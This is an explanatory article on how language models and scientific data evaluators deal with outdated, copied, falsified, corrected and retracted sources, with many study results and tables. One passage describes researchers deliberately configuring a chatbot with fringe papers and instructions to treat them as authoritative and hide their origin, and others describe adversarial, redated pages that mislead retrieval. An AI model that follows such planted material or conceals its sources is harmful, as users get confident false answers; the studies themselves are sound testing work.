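Outdated pages alone lowered each model's accuracy by about 6 points. The total drop grew to more than 27 points when the redated and falsified pages were added, and to more than 35 when the addresses were also hidden. The number of pages mattered much less than their kind. With 5, 10, 15 or 20 outdated pages, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy on a subset of 64 questions stayed between 58 and 63 percent.

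Hu and colleagues next swapped the pages' dates and web domains without changing their text. Swapping the dates of correct and outdated pages lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, and swapping the domains of correct and adversarial pages lowered it by 23.6 points. They conclude that models rely heavily on dates and sources, rather than content, to choose which pages to use.

Relying on these labels can be reasonable. The Particle Data Group's editors also consider where a result appeared, and they leave out most preprints. If two pages differ only in one name, their text gives a reader little reason to prefer either. But the swaps show how much models depend on the labels being accurate, and a website's owner can change a date in seconds.

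The falsified pages were artificial, and real misinformation may be easier or harder to spot. Two people checked 30 of the questions and could always identify the right answer despite the misleading pages, but some of the other questions may have been ambiguous. The controlled test also left out larger models such as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because of cost, and newer models have since overtaken all of these.

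### Selecting documents before answering

Evaluators select their data before they combine it, and Hu and colleagues tested a similar step called filtering. A model judges whether each document is relevant and reliable and meets the terms of the question, and only the documents that pass go on to the answering stage. With the redated and falsified pages present, filtering raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 43.1 to 57.6 percent. With the addresses hidden as well, it raised accuracy from 34.0 to 43.1 percent. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, improved by similar amounts.

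Filtering didn't help against natural distractors. With filtering, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy fell from 64.6 to 62.5 percent when the misleading pages were only outdated, and from 55.6 to 52.8 percent when some were off-target. A filter that removes too much can discard the right page, just as an evaluator can discard the one correct experiment.

Two other methods did no better than answering directly from all the pages. One ranked the documents by a combined score for relevance and date and kept the highest. With falsified pages present, GPT-5.4-mini scored 40.3 percent using this method. The other extracted a structured record from each document, with its candidate answer, supporting evidence, date and source, and then compared the records. This resembles the Particle Data Group's Listings, but accuracy fell to 35.4 percent. Structuring the evidence doesn't remove false entries. Taylor's conclusion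 that the choice of data matters more than the averaging procedure seems to apply here.

In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave GPT-5.1 a bad selection of papers. They used OpenAI's Custom GPT feature, which lets anyone attach documents and standing instructions to a model without retraining it. Two physicists chose ten papers on the fine-structure constant and ten on gravitational waves from viXra, an online repository for work outside the scientific mainstream. The model was instructed to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per subject.

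The physicists then asked both versions whether a closed mathematical expression gives the fine-structure constant. Scientists know of no valid one. Standard GPT-5.1 gave that answer, and the two physicists scored it 7 and 8 out of 10. The version with the viXra papers offered several formulas, built from numbers such as π and the golden ratio, and received 0 from both. It also described gravitational waves as real but "not spacetime ripples", and the physicists scored that answer 1 and 0.

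The answers were fluent and detailed, and Collins and colleagues see no reason why a non-specialist would doubt them. They present the work as a demonstration, and it can't separate the effect of the papers from the effect of the instructions. A model given the same papers but not told to trust them might have rejected them. But a user of the finished chatbot would see neither the papers nor the instructions. CODATA, by contrast, publishes its list of inputs, so an outsider can at least see which experiments it left out.

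### Copies and independent evidence

Web pages that repeat one original report are not separate evidence, and neither are papers that analyse the same data. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, examined 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and matched 18.9 percent of them to a near-copy from another outlet. In a labelled sample, most real matches were news-agency stories or articles shared between titles with the same owner. The true share of copied articles is probably higher, because the 200,000 articles were only about 28 percent of the collection and many copies had no match among them.

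A standard formula shows how much copying reduces the value of a large number of reports. Suppose N reports of a quantity have errors of the same size, σ, and that r is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. If r is 0, one report's error says nothing about another's, and if r is 1 the errors are identical. The variance of the average, which is the square of its standard uncertainty, is

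σ² × [1 + (N − 1)r] / N.

For n independent reports it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reports that would be equally informative:

n = N / [1 + (N − 1)r].

For ten pages with a correlation r of 0.8, n = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) = 10/8.2, or about 1.2. Adding more pages would barely raise n, because it cannot exceed 1/r, which is 1.25 here. An evaluator who treated the ten pages as independent would report an uncertainty almost three times too small. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, credit the formula to Clemen and Winkler (1985).

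The 0.8 is only an illustration, since the correlation between web pages is hard to measure. The formula also assumes that errors are numerical and follow a bell curve. Shao and colleagues worked out exact values for yes-or-no reports that are each right 65 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.70 independent ones, while the formula gives 1.88.

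Shared mistakes are the best sign of copying. *Data Fusion* (2015) explains that two accurate sources will agree on many correct facts even if neither copied the other, but if they also share many false values, copying becomes the likelier explanation. A database can use this to give copied claims less weight, but it needs many facts from each source, and a model that answers one question from ten pages usually has only one fact from each.

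### Whether models allow for copying

Metales and colleagues tested how repetition affects models by writing false news reports about invented people, so the reports were the models' only source of information about them. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, accepted 21 percent of the false claims when given one report and 90 percent when given three identical reports from different outlets. A note that all three were reprints of one story lowered the figure only to 82 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76 percent of the claims with three copies and none with the note. If it had correctly counted the copies as one source, it would have accepted about 64 percent, as it did with a single report and no note. It also rejected true claims when the note was included, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning.

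A model may recognise that two documents share an origin and still count them as independent evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical papers. STRIVE, a trial of the migraine drug erenumab, led to a main report and a later analysis. ARISE was an independent trial of the same drug. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly identified the paper from the independent trial in all ten attempts. But when it weighed the evidence for the drug, it counted the later STRIVE paper as independent support in all five attempts. It did the same for two other treatments.

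Under the Cochrane Handbook, a guide to reviewing clinical research, reviewers should link all reports of one study and keep the useful details from each. When Krishna and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the study identifiers and told it to combine evidence by trial, double counting fell from four attempts in five to none in each of two further cases. The sample is small, and the results for other models were mixed.

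Newer models do very well when they are told how the reports are related. Shao and colleagues told models about two sources that each issued three reports, and gave the accuracy of the reports and the correlation between them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in nearly every case. The cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5, which ran without extended reasoning, gave three exact copies almost as much weight as three independent reports.

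An instruction to count each source only once helped Haiku when the reports were exact copies but made it less accurate when they were independent. It also made the two strongest models less accurate when reports from the same source had independent errors, because they followed it and discarded useful evidence. These tests show that the best current models can do the arithmetic when told how correlated the reports are. Real web pages don't come with that information, and the tests didn't measure whether the models would notice that ten ordinary pages share an origin.

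Software can filter out some copied reports before a model sees the documents. Metales and colleagues grouped likely copies and showed the model only the earliest report from each group. In a test that inserted claims into real news articles, this cut Phi-4's acceptance of copied falsehoods from at least 57 percent to 9 percent. Its acceptance of true claims fell by only 2.4 percentage points.

Grouping copied articles together and requiring two groups before accepting a claim works badly. A text-matching program found 92 percent of lightly edited copies, but with ten copies the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57 percent, and each missed copy is counted as a new source. The program also missed every article that a language model had reworded. A second program, which compares the names and numbers in two articles, caught 91 percent of Phi-4's rewrites but only 17 percent of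 cases in which journalists had written different articles from the same source. Outlets that agree on a false story without copying each other's text would pass both tests.

What a model learned in training may not be independent of the documents it reads, because its training text probably included similar pages. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) found that models adopt a source's error more often when it matches a wrong answer to which they already assign a high probability. When a page agrees with what the model learned, that agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears.

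### Reporting the disagreement

Web pages rarely give uncertainties for their figures, so nobody can weight them as evaluators weight measurements, or use χ² to check whether they differ by more than their uncertainties would explain. Averaging them as if they were equally uncertain may produce a meaningless result. Three of the pages that Cattan and colleagues retrieved put the number of countries with same-sex marriage at 35, 37 and 38. The average is 36.7, which no page supports and which can't be a number of countries. The figures differ mainly because they come from different dates, so assigning a larger uncertainty would not help.

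Nobody can average names, or verdicts such as "the drug works" and "it does not". Choosing the most common answer is risky because sources may copy one another and because, as Taylor found with measurements, the majority is sometimes wrong. CODATA enlarges an uncertainty to warn readers that the inputs disagree. For a name or verdict, the nearest equivalent is to tell the reader that the sources disagree and list each answer with its date and supporting evidence.

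Models often fail to suit their answers to the type of conflict unless prompted. Cattan and colleagues used a language model to grade whether answers did so, and its grades matched human judgement in 89 percent of a sample. When the sources held conflicting opinions or findings, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with extended reasoning, responded suitably only 36.2 percent of the time. It tended to present one view, or several with a strong bias towards one. The figure rose to 73.3 percent when the researchers had the model identify the type of conflict before answering, and to 87.9 percent when they supplied the correct type. Much of the remaining difficulty therefore lay in recognising the type of conflict.

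A general request to assess the sources may be less effective. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), Schuster, Gautam and Markert studied how repeating a claim can override a model's usual preference for some sources over others. Telling the open OLMo models to consider credibility and repetition weakened this effect but didn't reliably restore the original preferences.

Reporting a disagreement that isn't real also misleads people. When the documents in Cattan and colleagues' test agreed, having the model identify the category first lowered the share of suitable answers from 78.4 to 74.7 percent, and a common fault was expressing unnecessary doubt. The Particle Data Group applies its scale factor only when scatter exceeds a threshold, but web pages have no such threshold, so a model has to judge from the text whether a dispute is real.

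Sometimes a user needs a single answer despite the conflict. Pham Van and Tran's scoring adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so a system should answer only if its probability of being right is above one half. If a wrong answer lost three times as many points as a right one gained, the threshold would be three quarters. Their system has the model list separately what the document contains and what the model can recall. It then estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right, taking into account how often documents in that collection are right.

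On the main test, with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the system's percentage of right answers exceeded its percentage of wrong ones by 45.3 points, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method. The advantage disappeared on questions about housing law, where the model had too little knowledge for its own answers to be a useful check. On another outside test, the version built on Llama-3.1-8B gave its answers an average probability of 49 percent in cases where only 18 percent were right.

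## Marking what has been superseded, corrected or withdrawn

One statement supersedes another when readers should use it in place of the older one. The older statement may have been sound when it was made. CODATA's 2018 value of the fine-structure constant was the best available until the 2022 value replaced it, and "Tom Wolf is governor of Pennsylvania" was true until January 2023. A correction fixes a mistake in a published text. For example, the French text of a European Union directive on working time in road transport required records to be kept for at least one year, until a later notice changed this to two. A retraction withdraws a whole paper, usually because of errors or misconduct, and puts nothing in its place. *Nature* retracted a report of superconductivity near room temperature because the paper misdescribed the materials, the measurements and the data processing.

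A superseded statement can still be useful for answering questions about the past, such as who governed Pennsylvania in 2020. A corrected error like the one-year rule is useful only for showing what the first printing contained. After a retraction, the right answer may be that nobody knows whether the claim is true. A database that overwrote its old entries would lose these distinctions.

### Release numbers, errata and ranks

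CODATA labels each set of constants with a year, so anyone who writes "CODATA 2018" identifies a superseded value exactly. Nuclear data libraries use version numbers instead. Nobre, Capote and colleagues (2025), in *ENDF/B-VIII.1*, document the newest American library of recommended nuclear reaction data, which engineers use to simulate reactors. Its editors class it as a minor release after ENDF/B-VIII.0 because the international standards behind the data did not change. That label is easy to misread, since the release includes new evaluations of the main uranium and plutonium isotopes. The file count is also a poor guide to how much changed, because the neutron section grew only from 557 files to 558, but many of those files have new contents.

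The editors therefore list every file in an appendix. Each row gives the library the file came from, the year of its last significant change, and the laboratory and year responsible for each range of neutron energies. Evaluations new in this release are in bold. One date wouldn't be enough. The oxygen-17 file, for example, was last modified in 2023, but its evaluation dates from 1978. For selenium-74, the library uses a Japanese evaluation from 1990, with a comment that a newer one from 2009 exists.

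A later release can also be worse for some purposes. Problems in ENDF/B-VIII.0 hindered its use for commercial reactors whose fuel stays in the core for a long time. Nobre and colleagues report that, for these reactors, the new library performs much like ENDF/B-VII.1, the release before VIII.0. Their editing rules include "do no harm", and anyone who proposes a change must show that it is an improvement. Reviewers comment on each file in an online repository that preserves the changes and the discussion.

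Between editions, the Particle Data Group publishes a dated list of errors. On 12 January 2026 its editors corrected seven figures for how often the tau lepton decays in particular ways, and three days later they corrected the same figures in the Particle Listings. In April they reported that a calculation had accidentally left out a term, which made some results too weak. Other entries only fix a wrong reference. These changes required no new measurement. A citation to "the 2025 edition" doesn't show whether the writer used a figure from before or after it was corrected.

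Wikidata, a free database that volunteers edit, attaches a rank to every statement. The rules in Wikidata's *Help:Ranking*, as they stood in March 2022, allow three:

- Preferred, for the most current value or the one that best represents consensus, such as a city's present mayor.
- Normal, the default, which implies no judgement. Former mayors keep this rank.
- Deprecated, for statements that contain errors or that people once believed but that were never true, such as the claim that the Earth is the centre of the cosmos.

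Editors therefore add start and end times to a value that used to be true, instead of deprecating it. These times go in qualifiers, which are extra fields on the statement. Editors keep deprecated statements partly so that nobody adds the same mistake again, and they can record why a statement was deprecated.

These rules are harder to apply to a superseded measurement. CODATA's 2018 value of the fine-structure constant was never exactly right, which could justify deprecating it, but it is correct as a record of what physicists recommended in 2018. An editor could keep it at normal rank with a date and mark the 2022 value as preferred.

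A simple Wikidata query returns the preferred value, or the normal ones if none is preferred, and never a deprecated one. But it returns only the value, so a programmer has to write a longer query to get the start time, end time and references. A system that gives a language model the results of simple queries therefore leaves out the dates that volunteers entered.

### When a fact held and when someone recorded it

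Database designers distinguish the period during which a fact was true from the period during which a database contained it. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) calls these valid time and transaction time. The example below uses the real dates of two Pennsylvania governors and invented dates for the database entries. "Open" means no end date has been entered yet.

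| Governor | In office from | In office until | In the database from | In the database until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Wolf | 20 January 2014 | open | 2 March 2015 | 9 March 2015 |
| Tom Wolf | 20 January 2015 | open | 9 March 2015 | 1 February 2023 |
| Tom Wolf | 20 January 2015 | 17 January 2023 | 1 February 2023 | open |
| Josh Shapiro | 17 January 2023 | open | 1 February 2023 | open |

The row with the year 2014 contained a typing error, and an editor replaced it a week later. The replacement was correct until Shapiro took office, after which the database was out of date until 1 February 2023. A query for the current governor on 25 January 2023 would have returned Wolf, but a query today for the governor on that date returns Shapiro. An auditor who wants to know why a letter of 25 January was addressed to Wolf needs the closed rows as well. Each period includes its first day but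 not its last, so the two terms don't overlap on 17 January.

Several recent memory systems for AI agents work this way. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes one that retires an outdated fact instead of deleting it and adds a pointer to its replacement. An earlier version saved space by merging facts that looked nearly the same, but it did worse than ordinary retrieval on questions about things that had not changed, because merging had removed details.

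Valid time is much harder to obtain than transaction time, which a computer's clock supplies. In the *Graph-Native* system, a fact's valid time typically starts when the fact comes up in conversation. If a user mentions in June that she moved house in March, the system will probably date the move to June.

### One outdated document, with and without an end date

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether language models can use this information. Of their 317 reversals, 100 concern law, 70 platform policy and 60 software, and the rest are medical. In one legal example, the US Supreme Court in 2024 overruled *Chevron*, a decision that had made courts defer to federal agencies for four decades.

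The researchers asked the questions without any document and kept only those that a model answered correctly. They then added a one-line document giving a year and the former recommendation. With no instruction to trust that line, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 30 percent of its correct medical answers and Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 37 percent. When the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the figures rose to 66 and 75 percent. Describing the document as "most current" made no difference once the prompt included that instruction.

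The losses varied by field. With the instruction, four open models lost 66 to 91 percent of their correct answers in medicine, 41 to 54 percent in platform policy, 20 to 62 percent in law and 17 to 35 percent in software. The larger models were not consistently more resistant. GPT-5.5 lost most of its correct answers in medicine, but only 12 of 46 in law and 4 of 33 in software and policy combined. A single line gives a model very little to judge by, whereas a full web page might contain more signs of its age.

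These tests don't show whether the models ignored the dates or simply trusted whatever they were given. For 50 reversals, Ahmed and colleagues therefore kept the old document, the question and the answer options identical and changed only the date on which the question was supposedly asked. On one date the document was still valid, and on the other it had been superseded. A model that uses dates properly should choose the old answer on the earlier date and the new answer on the later one. The researchers measured this with the gap

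G = R(valid) − R(superseded),

where R is the share of cases in which the model chose the old answer. A model that always switches correctly scores 1, and one that ignores the date scores 0. In two further versions the prompt also stated when the old guidance stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
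| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, the two large models switched correctly in only 6 and 7 of the 50 cases. With a stated end date, Qwen2.5-72B switched in all 50, and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 or 50 depending on the format. The small models improved much less.

The version with dates alone is hard because a guideline from 2015 may well still apply in 2024, so a model can answer correctly only if it knows that a change came in between. Once the prompt includes the end date, the model just has to compare two dates. The result is therefore better evidence that the models lacked the end date than that large models reason badly about time. Ahmed and colleagues similarly think that retrieval systems should store the period of validity as well as the date of publication.

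In the two large models, they also copied the internal representation of the question's date from the prompt where the document was valid into the prompt where it had lapsed. The models then preferred the old answer almost as strongly as when the document was valid. Copying the document's date instead had hardly any effect. Some of the components involved also helped the models compare ordinary dates and decide whether a number exceeded a threshold.

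A model may still follow a document that it labels as outdated. When asked separately about each medical document, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated ones as superseded. But when it then had to answer questions and was told to follow the document, it got 35 wrong out of the 53 it could answer correctly without one. It also wrongly labelled 39 of the 87 up-to-date documents as superseded.

### Ranking by date and ranking by validity

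A search system can try to keep old documents away from the model in the first place. Ahmed and colleagues built test collections with one up-to-date and two outdated documents for each question, and ranked them by the score

s = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × (1 if the text mentions being superseded or replacing something, otherwise 0).

Similarity measures how closely the document matches the question. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest document in the collection to 1 for the newest. When the dates were correct, this ranking reduced the rate at which outdated documents spoiled answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, compared with ranking by similarity alone. For GPT-4o on medical questions, the rate fell from 62.1 to 52.9 percent, so outdated documents still spoiled more than half the answers. Without dates, the ranking made no reliable difference. With false dates, it never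 chose the up-to-date document, which was worse than ignoring dates. TREK, the study of search-based systems by Hu and colleagues, found a similar dependence on accurate dates.

Another weakness of ranking by date is that a newer document does not necessarily replace an older one. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) treats recency as a preference that a good match can outweigh, and supersession as a yes-or-no condition. A blog post from last week doesn't repeal a statute from 1990, but a court decision that overrules an earlier decision ends the earlier one's authority, even if the earlier one matches the question better.

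Preferring the newest source also fails when the question is about the past. Someone disputing a 2019 tax bill needs the rules for 2019, not the newest page. *TimelyRAG* (2026) handles this by measuring the distance between the date in the question and the period for which each clause was valid. The distance is zero if the date falls inside the period and otherwise grows with the gap to the nearer end. When the system uses the date a document became available, it also rules out documents that did not yet exist on the date the question asks about. This prevents it from explaining a 2019 decision with a notice published in 2021.

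### Corrections that don't reach the models

Official corrections usually appear in a separate document and leave the faulty original online. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, checked a public collection of EU law that developers use to train AI models. Of the 2,082 corrected passages that the method could test, 1,989 (95.5 percent) still had the original mistake. In a random sample of 100 corrections, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. The count fell to 20 when Gracia left out changes of scope, which are the most debatable.

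Gracia then asked five models 59 questions about such passages without giving them any documents. In 57 percent of the answers, the models gave neither version. When they gave one, it was the mistaken version 45 percent of the time. Shown both versions side by side and asked which one applied, they chose correctly in 53 percent of cases, which is close to chance. The four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. When each passage had its date and a label identifying it as the original or the correction, those four chose correctly 99 to 100 percent of the time, and the smallest model did so 65 percent of the time.

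The labelled test was easy because the prompt identified one passage as coming from an official correction. Gracia also co-founded a company that sells tools in this field, and relied on a single AI model for nearly all the reading and classification. A separate test showed no sign that training on the collection Gracia examined had made a model favour the faulty versions, so the models' mistakes may not come from that collection. Even so, the side-by-side results agree with those of Ahmed and colleagues. In both studies, large models did poorly when they had to work out which text applied, and almost perfectly when a label identified it.

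### Retracted papers

A retraction is easy to miss because the paper often stays in circulation unchanged. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a collection of scientific papers used for training, contains about 12,200 retracted papers, and that nothing in the collection mentions the retraction for 79 percent of them. Researchers miss retractions too. In a random sample of 397 retracted papers, 53 percent were cited at least a year after they were retracted.

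Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three open-weight models without web access. The test covered 161 high-profile papers that journals had retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Given the title and abstract, the models identified only 12 to 18 percent as retracted, and even then they often gave the wrong reasons for the retraction. In many of the cases where they denied a retraction, they said that the text provided did not mention one, which suggests that they had only searched the abstract for a notice.

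When given the full text of 34,070 other papers, the models wrongly reported a retraction only 55 times, or in about 0.1 percent of usable answers. In some of these cases, they made up detailed retraction notices. The collection also happened to include three papers whose titles began with "RETRACTED:", which the models identified in eight of nine attempts when given the full text. This sample is tiny, but it fits the pattern in the other studies, where most of the difference came from whether the document was plainly labeled.

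AI tools often mishandle retracted papers, even though a system with web access could look up each one. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. Each tool had to give an overview of the topic, list relevant articles, summarise the paper, state whether it had been retracted and explain why. ChatGPT 5 did best, completing every task correctly for 8 of the 15 papers. Three tools made for researchers, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, got no paper fully right. In topic overviews, the nine tools presented between 2 and 8 of the 15 papers without a warning. The marking was strict, because calling a retracted paper "controversial" counted as an error, and newer versions may do better. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some of the research tools rely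 on databases whose owners do not regularly add new retractions.

In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, a study of stem-cell research, ChatGPT based 74 of 93 answers on retracted articles, Grok 3 based 53 on them and DeepSeek only one. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying which article a question referred to, so DeepSeek's low figure doesn't prove that it was more careful. It may have failed to find the retracted articles.

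*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes to score AI research systems on this directly:

R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations given as support).

A report with 20 citations, one of them to a retracted paper with no warning, scores 0.95. Most papers are never retracted, so even a system that doesn't check for retractions will score close to 1 on ordinary topics. The score is informative mainly for subjects where retractions are common. In an earlier study cited by the paper, ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers, and none mentioned the problem.

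### Answer keys that go out of date

Benchmarks, the sets of questions that researchers use to compare models, have answer keys that go out of date. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) identified the time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks and compared the answer keys with current answers from the web. As of July 2025, between 24 percent (Natural Questions) and 64 percent (BoolQ) of the answers to those questions no longer matched. A benchmark from 2023 still listed China as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it.

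An outdated answer key can make a newer model look worse than it is by marking up-to-date answers as wrong. This happened to GPT-4o-mini on 17 to 24 percent of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the benchmark. It mostly happened less often to the smaller and older models, because fewer of their answers were up to date.

The percentages are inexact because part of the apparent ageing is search error. People who checked a sample of the automated searches accepted 89.5 percent of the answers. Age alone doesn't explain the differences between benchmarks, since the answer key of TruthfulQA, from 2022, was more outdated than that of Natural Questions, from 2019.

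BoolQ also supplies a passage with each question, and these passages have become outdated along with the answer key. Without the passage, Qwen2.5-7B matched current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than it matched the old key. With the passage, it matched current facts 12.2 points less often. If the model were scored against the old key, adding the passage would appear to improve its accuracy.

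Ahmed and colleagues treat their benchmark like a numbered release. They keep one version fixed so that published scores remain comparable, and they plan to record later reversals in new versions with a change log.

### Who could supply an end date

Most web pages give no end date for their claims, and the writer usually couldn't provide one. Someone who names a company's chief executive doesn't know when that will stop being true. This is a serious objection to any system that depends on validity periods. *post-graph-rag* (2026), which describes a retrieval system that stores them, acknowledges that ordinary prose rarely gives dates. The system discards vague dates such as "later" on the principle that "a wrong date is worse than no date", and treats undated facts as valid at all times. That default suits constants such as the mass of the electron much better than facts that change, such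 as who runs a company.

The system relies mainly on order instead. Its operator lists the relations that cannot hold at the same time and supplies the documents in sequence, for example by financial year. If two statements conflict, the one from the later document takes precedence. This works well for a series of annual reports from one company. But on the open web, a page published today can repeat an outdated fact from 2019, and the rule would replace the right answer with the old one.

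Software can also infer a statement's end date from a page's revision history. The method in *NuggetIndex* (2026) starts with any dates in the text. If a statement appears in one revision but not the next, the software sets the end date no later than the date of that next revision. It also moves the end date to the start of a conflicting later statement if at least two pieces of evidence support the later one. Some of these dates will be wrong, because an editor may delete a true sentence to save space or take weeks to remove a false one. Revision dates record when someone changed the page, so they only estimate when the fact changed.

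Some end dates are public in advance, such as those of the UN Secretary-General's term, temporary laws and, often, support for a software version. For most other facts, nobody knows the end date until someone issues a replacement, so the issuer is best placed to record what was replaced and when. A medical society that revises a guideline, for example, could name the recommendation it withdraws and the day the change takes effect.

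Several institutions already publish machine-readable records of what has been superseded, corrected or withdrawn. According to Gracia, EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, links acts to their corrections and consolidated versions, the RFC Editor publishes errata to internet standards, and Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, lists retractions. This information is missing mostly from copies. Of 124 corrected EU errors that Gracia found repeated on the web, 113 were on sites outside the EU's control, where officials cannot add a label. A retrieval system would have to recognise which act or paper a page reproduces and look up its status at the source. This is quite practical for scientific papers, since OpenAlex, a free index of research, correctly flagged 392 of the 397 retracted papers in Gracia's sample. It is much less practical for news stories and company web pages, which no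 registry tracks. For those, a system can at best estimate how long a fact of that kind usually stays true.

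## Closing dates in databases and knowledge cutoffs in models

A database's closing date is the announced day after which new results are held for the next release. Readers can use it to tell which results the evaluators could have used. Developers of language models publish a knowledge cutoff, usually a single month, which looks similar. Users can infer much less from it, because nobody has checked that the model learned what people knew by then.

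### What a closing date promises

For the 2022 constants, Mohr and colleagues considered all the data available by midnight on 31 December 2022. Results had to be available by then at least as a preprint, a paper posted online before journal publication. Any data they used from a paper dated 2023 or later were therefore already public by the deadline.

A reader can assume that the evaluators considered every relevant result from before the closing date, including those they left out, and used none from after it. The article came out in April 2025, so a reader who relied on the publication date instead would date its contents more than two years too recent.

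Mohr and colleagues also named important results that came too late to include, among them new values for the mass of the helium nucleus and for the muon's magnetism, and a recalculation of part of the theory of the electron's magnetism. The team at Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, posted the muon result on 11 August 2023, based on three runs of its experiment. CODATA had used only the first run, whose uncertainty was 2.3 times larger. Because the two results agreed so well, Mohr and colleagues estimated that including the new one would hardly have changed the recommended value.

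CODATA's *Mission and objectives* gives 31 December 2026 as the closing date for the next adjustment. The task group's last listed meeting before then was on 5 and 6 November at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM, 2026). In early December 2026, the recommended constants still rest on data from before the 2022 closing date, almost four years ago. The group may have a new measurement of Newton's gravitational constant to consider, since its members discussed one in September 2025. CODATA plans to release the results in early 2027, which would be unusually fast. After the 2022 closing date, the group took more than eight months to meet to discuss preliminary results, and the values came out in 2024.

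The Particle Data Group (PDG) goes by publication dates instead of preprint dates. Under its *PDG Schedule for 2026 Edition*, the editors searched for papers published up to 6 January 2026. The physicist overseeing a section could add others until 9 February, and after that only the group leader could approve an addition, in special cases. The target for online publication was 1 June. The editors needed the months in between to enter the measurements, check them and update the fits and summary tables. A paper posted as a preprint in December 2025 but published in March 2026 would have met a CODATA-style deadline at the end of the year but missed the PDG's.

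The PDG's review articles had an earlier closing date than its data. Authors had to finish them by October 2025, and in 2026 they could make only minimal updates to match the new numbers. One edition can therefore contain a measurement published in January and a discussion completed the previous autumn.

### A consistent set or a current one

CODATA releases its constants together because equations link them. The mass of the electron, for example, is

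mₑ = 2hR∞ / (cα²),

where h is the Planck constant, c is the speed of light, α is the fine-structure constant and R∞ is the Rydberg constant, which sets the frequencies of light that hydrogen absorbs. Between the 2018 and 2022 releases, α fell by about 0.68 parts per billion. If someone put the new α into this equation but kept the old electron mass, the two sides would differ by twice that, or about 1.4 parts per billion. The stated uncertainty of the mass is only 0.31 parts per billion, so the mismatch could pass for a real physical effect.

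If evaluators updated each constant as soon as a new paper appeared, they would keep creating such mismatches unless they recalculated the whole set every time. Waiting keeps the set consistent, but the set goes out of date between releases. Experimenters can make later updates easier by publishing what they measured directly. For example, the Fermilab team reports a ratio of two frequencies, from which anyone can recalculate the muon's magnetism when the other constants change.

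NIST's Thermodynamics Research Center handles the trade-off differently. Engineers need boiling points, densities and similar properties for far more substances than evaluators could review one by one, so the centre stores published measurements with their uncertainties, and a program called ThermoData Engine evaluates them when a user asks for a property. NIST calls this dynamic data evaluation. Experts put their judgement into the program's rules instead of into each recommended value. The program also checks that a substance's related properties are consistent with each other.

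A value computed on request can include last month's measurements, but two engineers who ask in different months may get different answers. Each has to record the version of the data and software, or nobody can reproduce the value later. Retrieval-grounded models also produce answers on request from whatever the store contains at the time, but usually without checking that the retrieved facts are consistent with each other. One answer may therefore combine a company's new chief executive with last year's revenue.

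### How a 4.2-sigma gap closed

The muon's magnetism shows what can change after a closing date. Its anomaly, a_μ, is the small fraction by which the magnetism exceeds the prediction of the simplest quantum theory. The table compares CODATA's 2022 figures with those that Hertzog and Hoferichter prepared for the PDG in *Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2025), all in units of 10⁻¹¹.

| | CODATA 2022 | PDG review | Change |
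|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | 116 592 062(41) | 116 592 071.5(14.5) | +9.5 |
| Theory | 116 591 809(44) | 116 592 033(62) | +224 |
| Experiment minus theory | 253(60) | 38(63) | −215 |

One sigma is the combined standard uncertainty of experiment and theory. For the CODATA figures it is √(41² + 44²), or about 60, so the gap of 253 is the 4.2 sigma that Mohr and colleagues reported. If the uncertainties were right, chance would very rarely produce a gap that large, and many physicists hoped it came from undiscovered particles. The newer gap is 0.6 sigma, which is compatible with zero.

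The experimental value rose by only about a quarter of its 2022 uncertainty, while the theoretical value rose by five times its own. Almost all of the theoretical increase comes from hadrons, which are particles made of quarks. Their contribution was 6937(44) in CODATA's figures and adds up to about 7160 in the newer ones.

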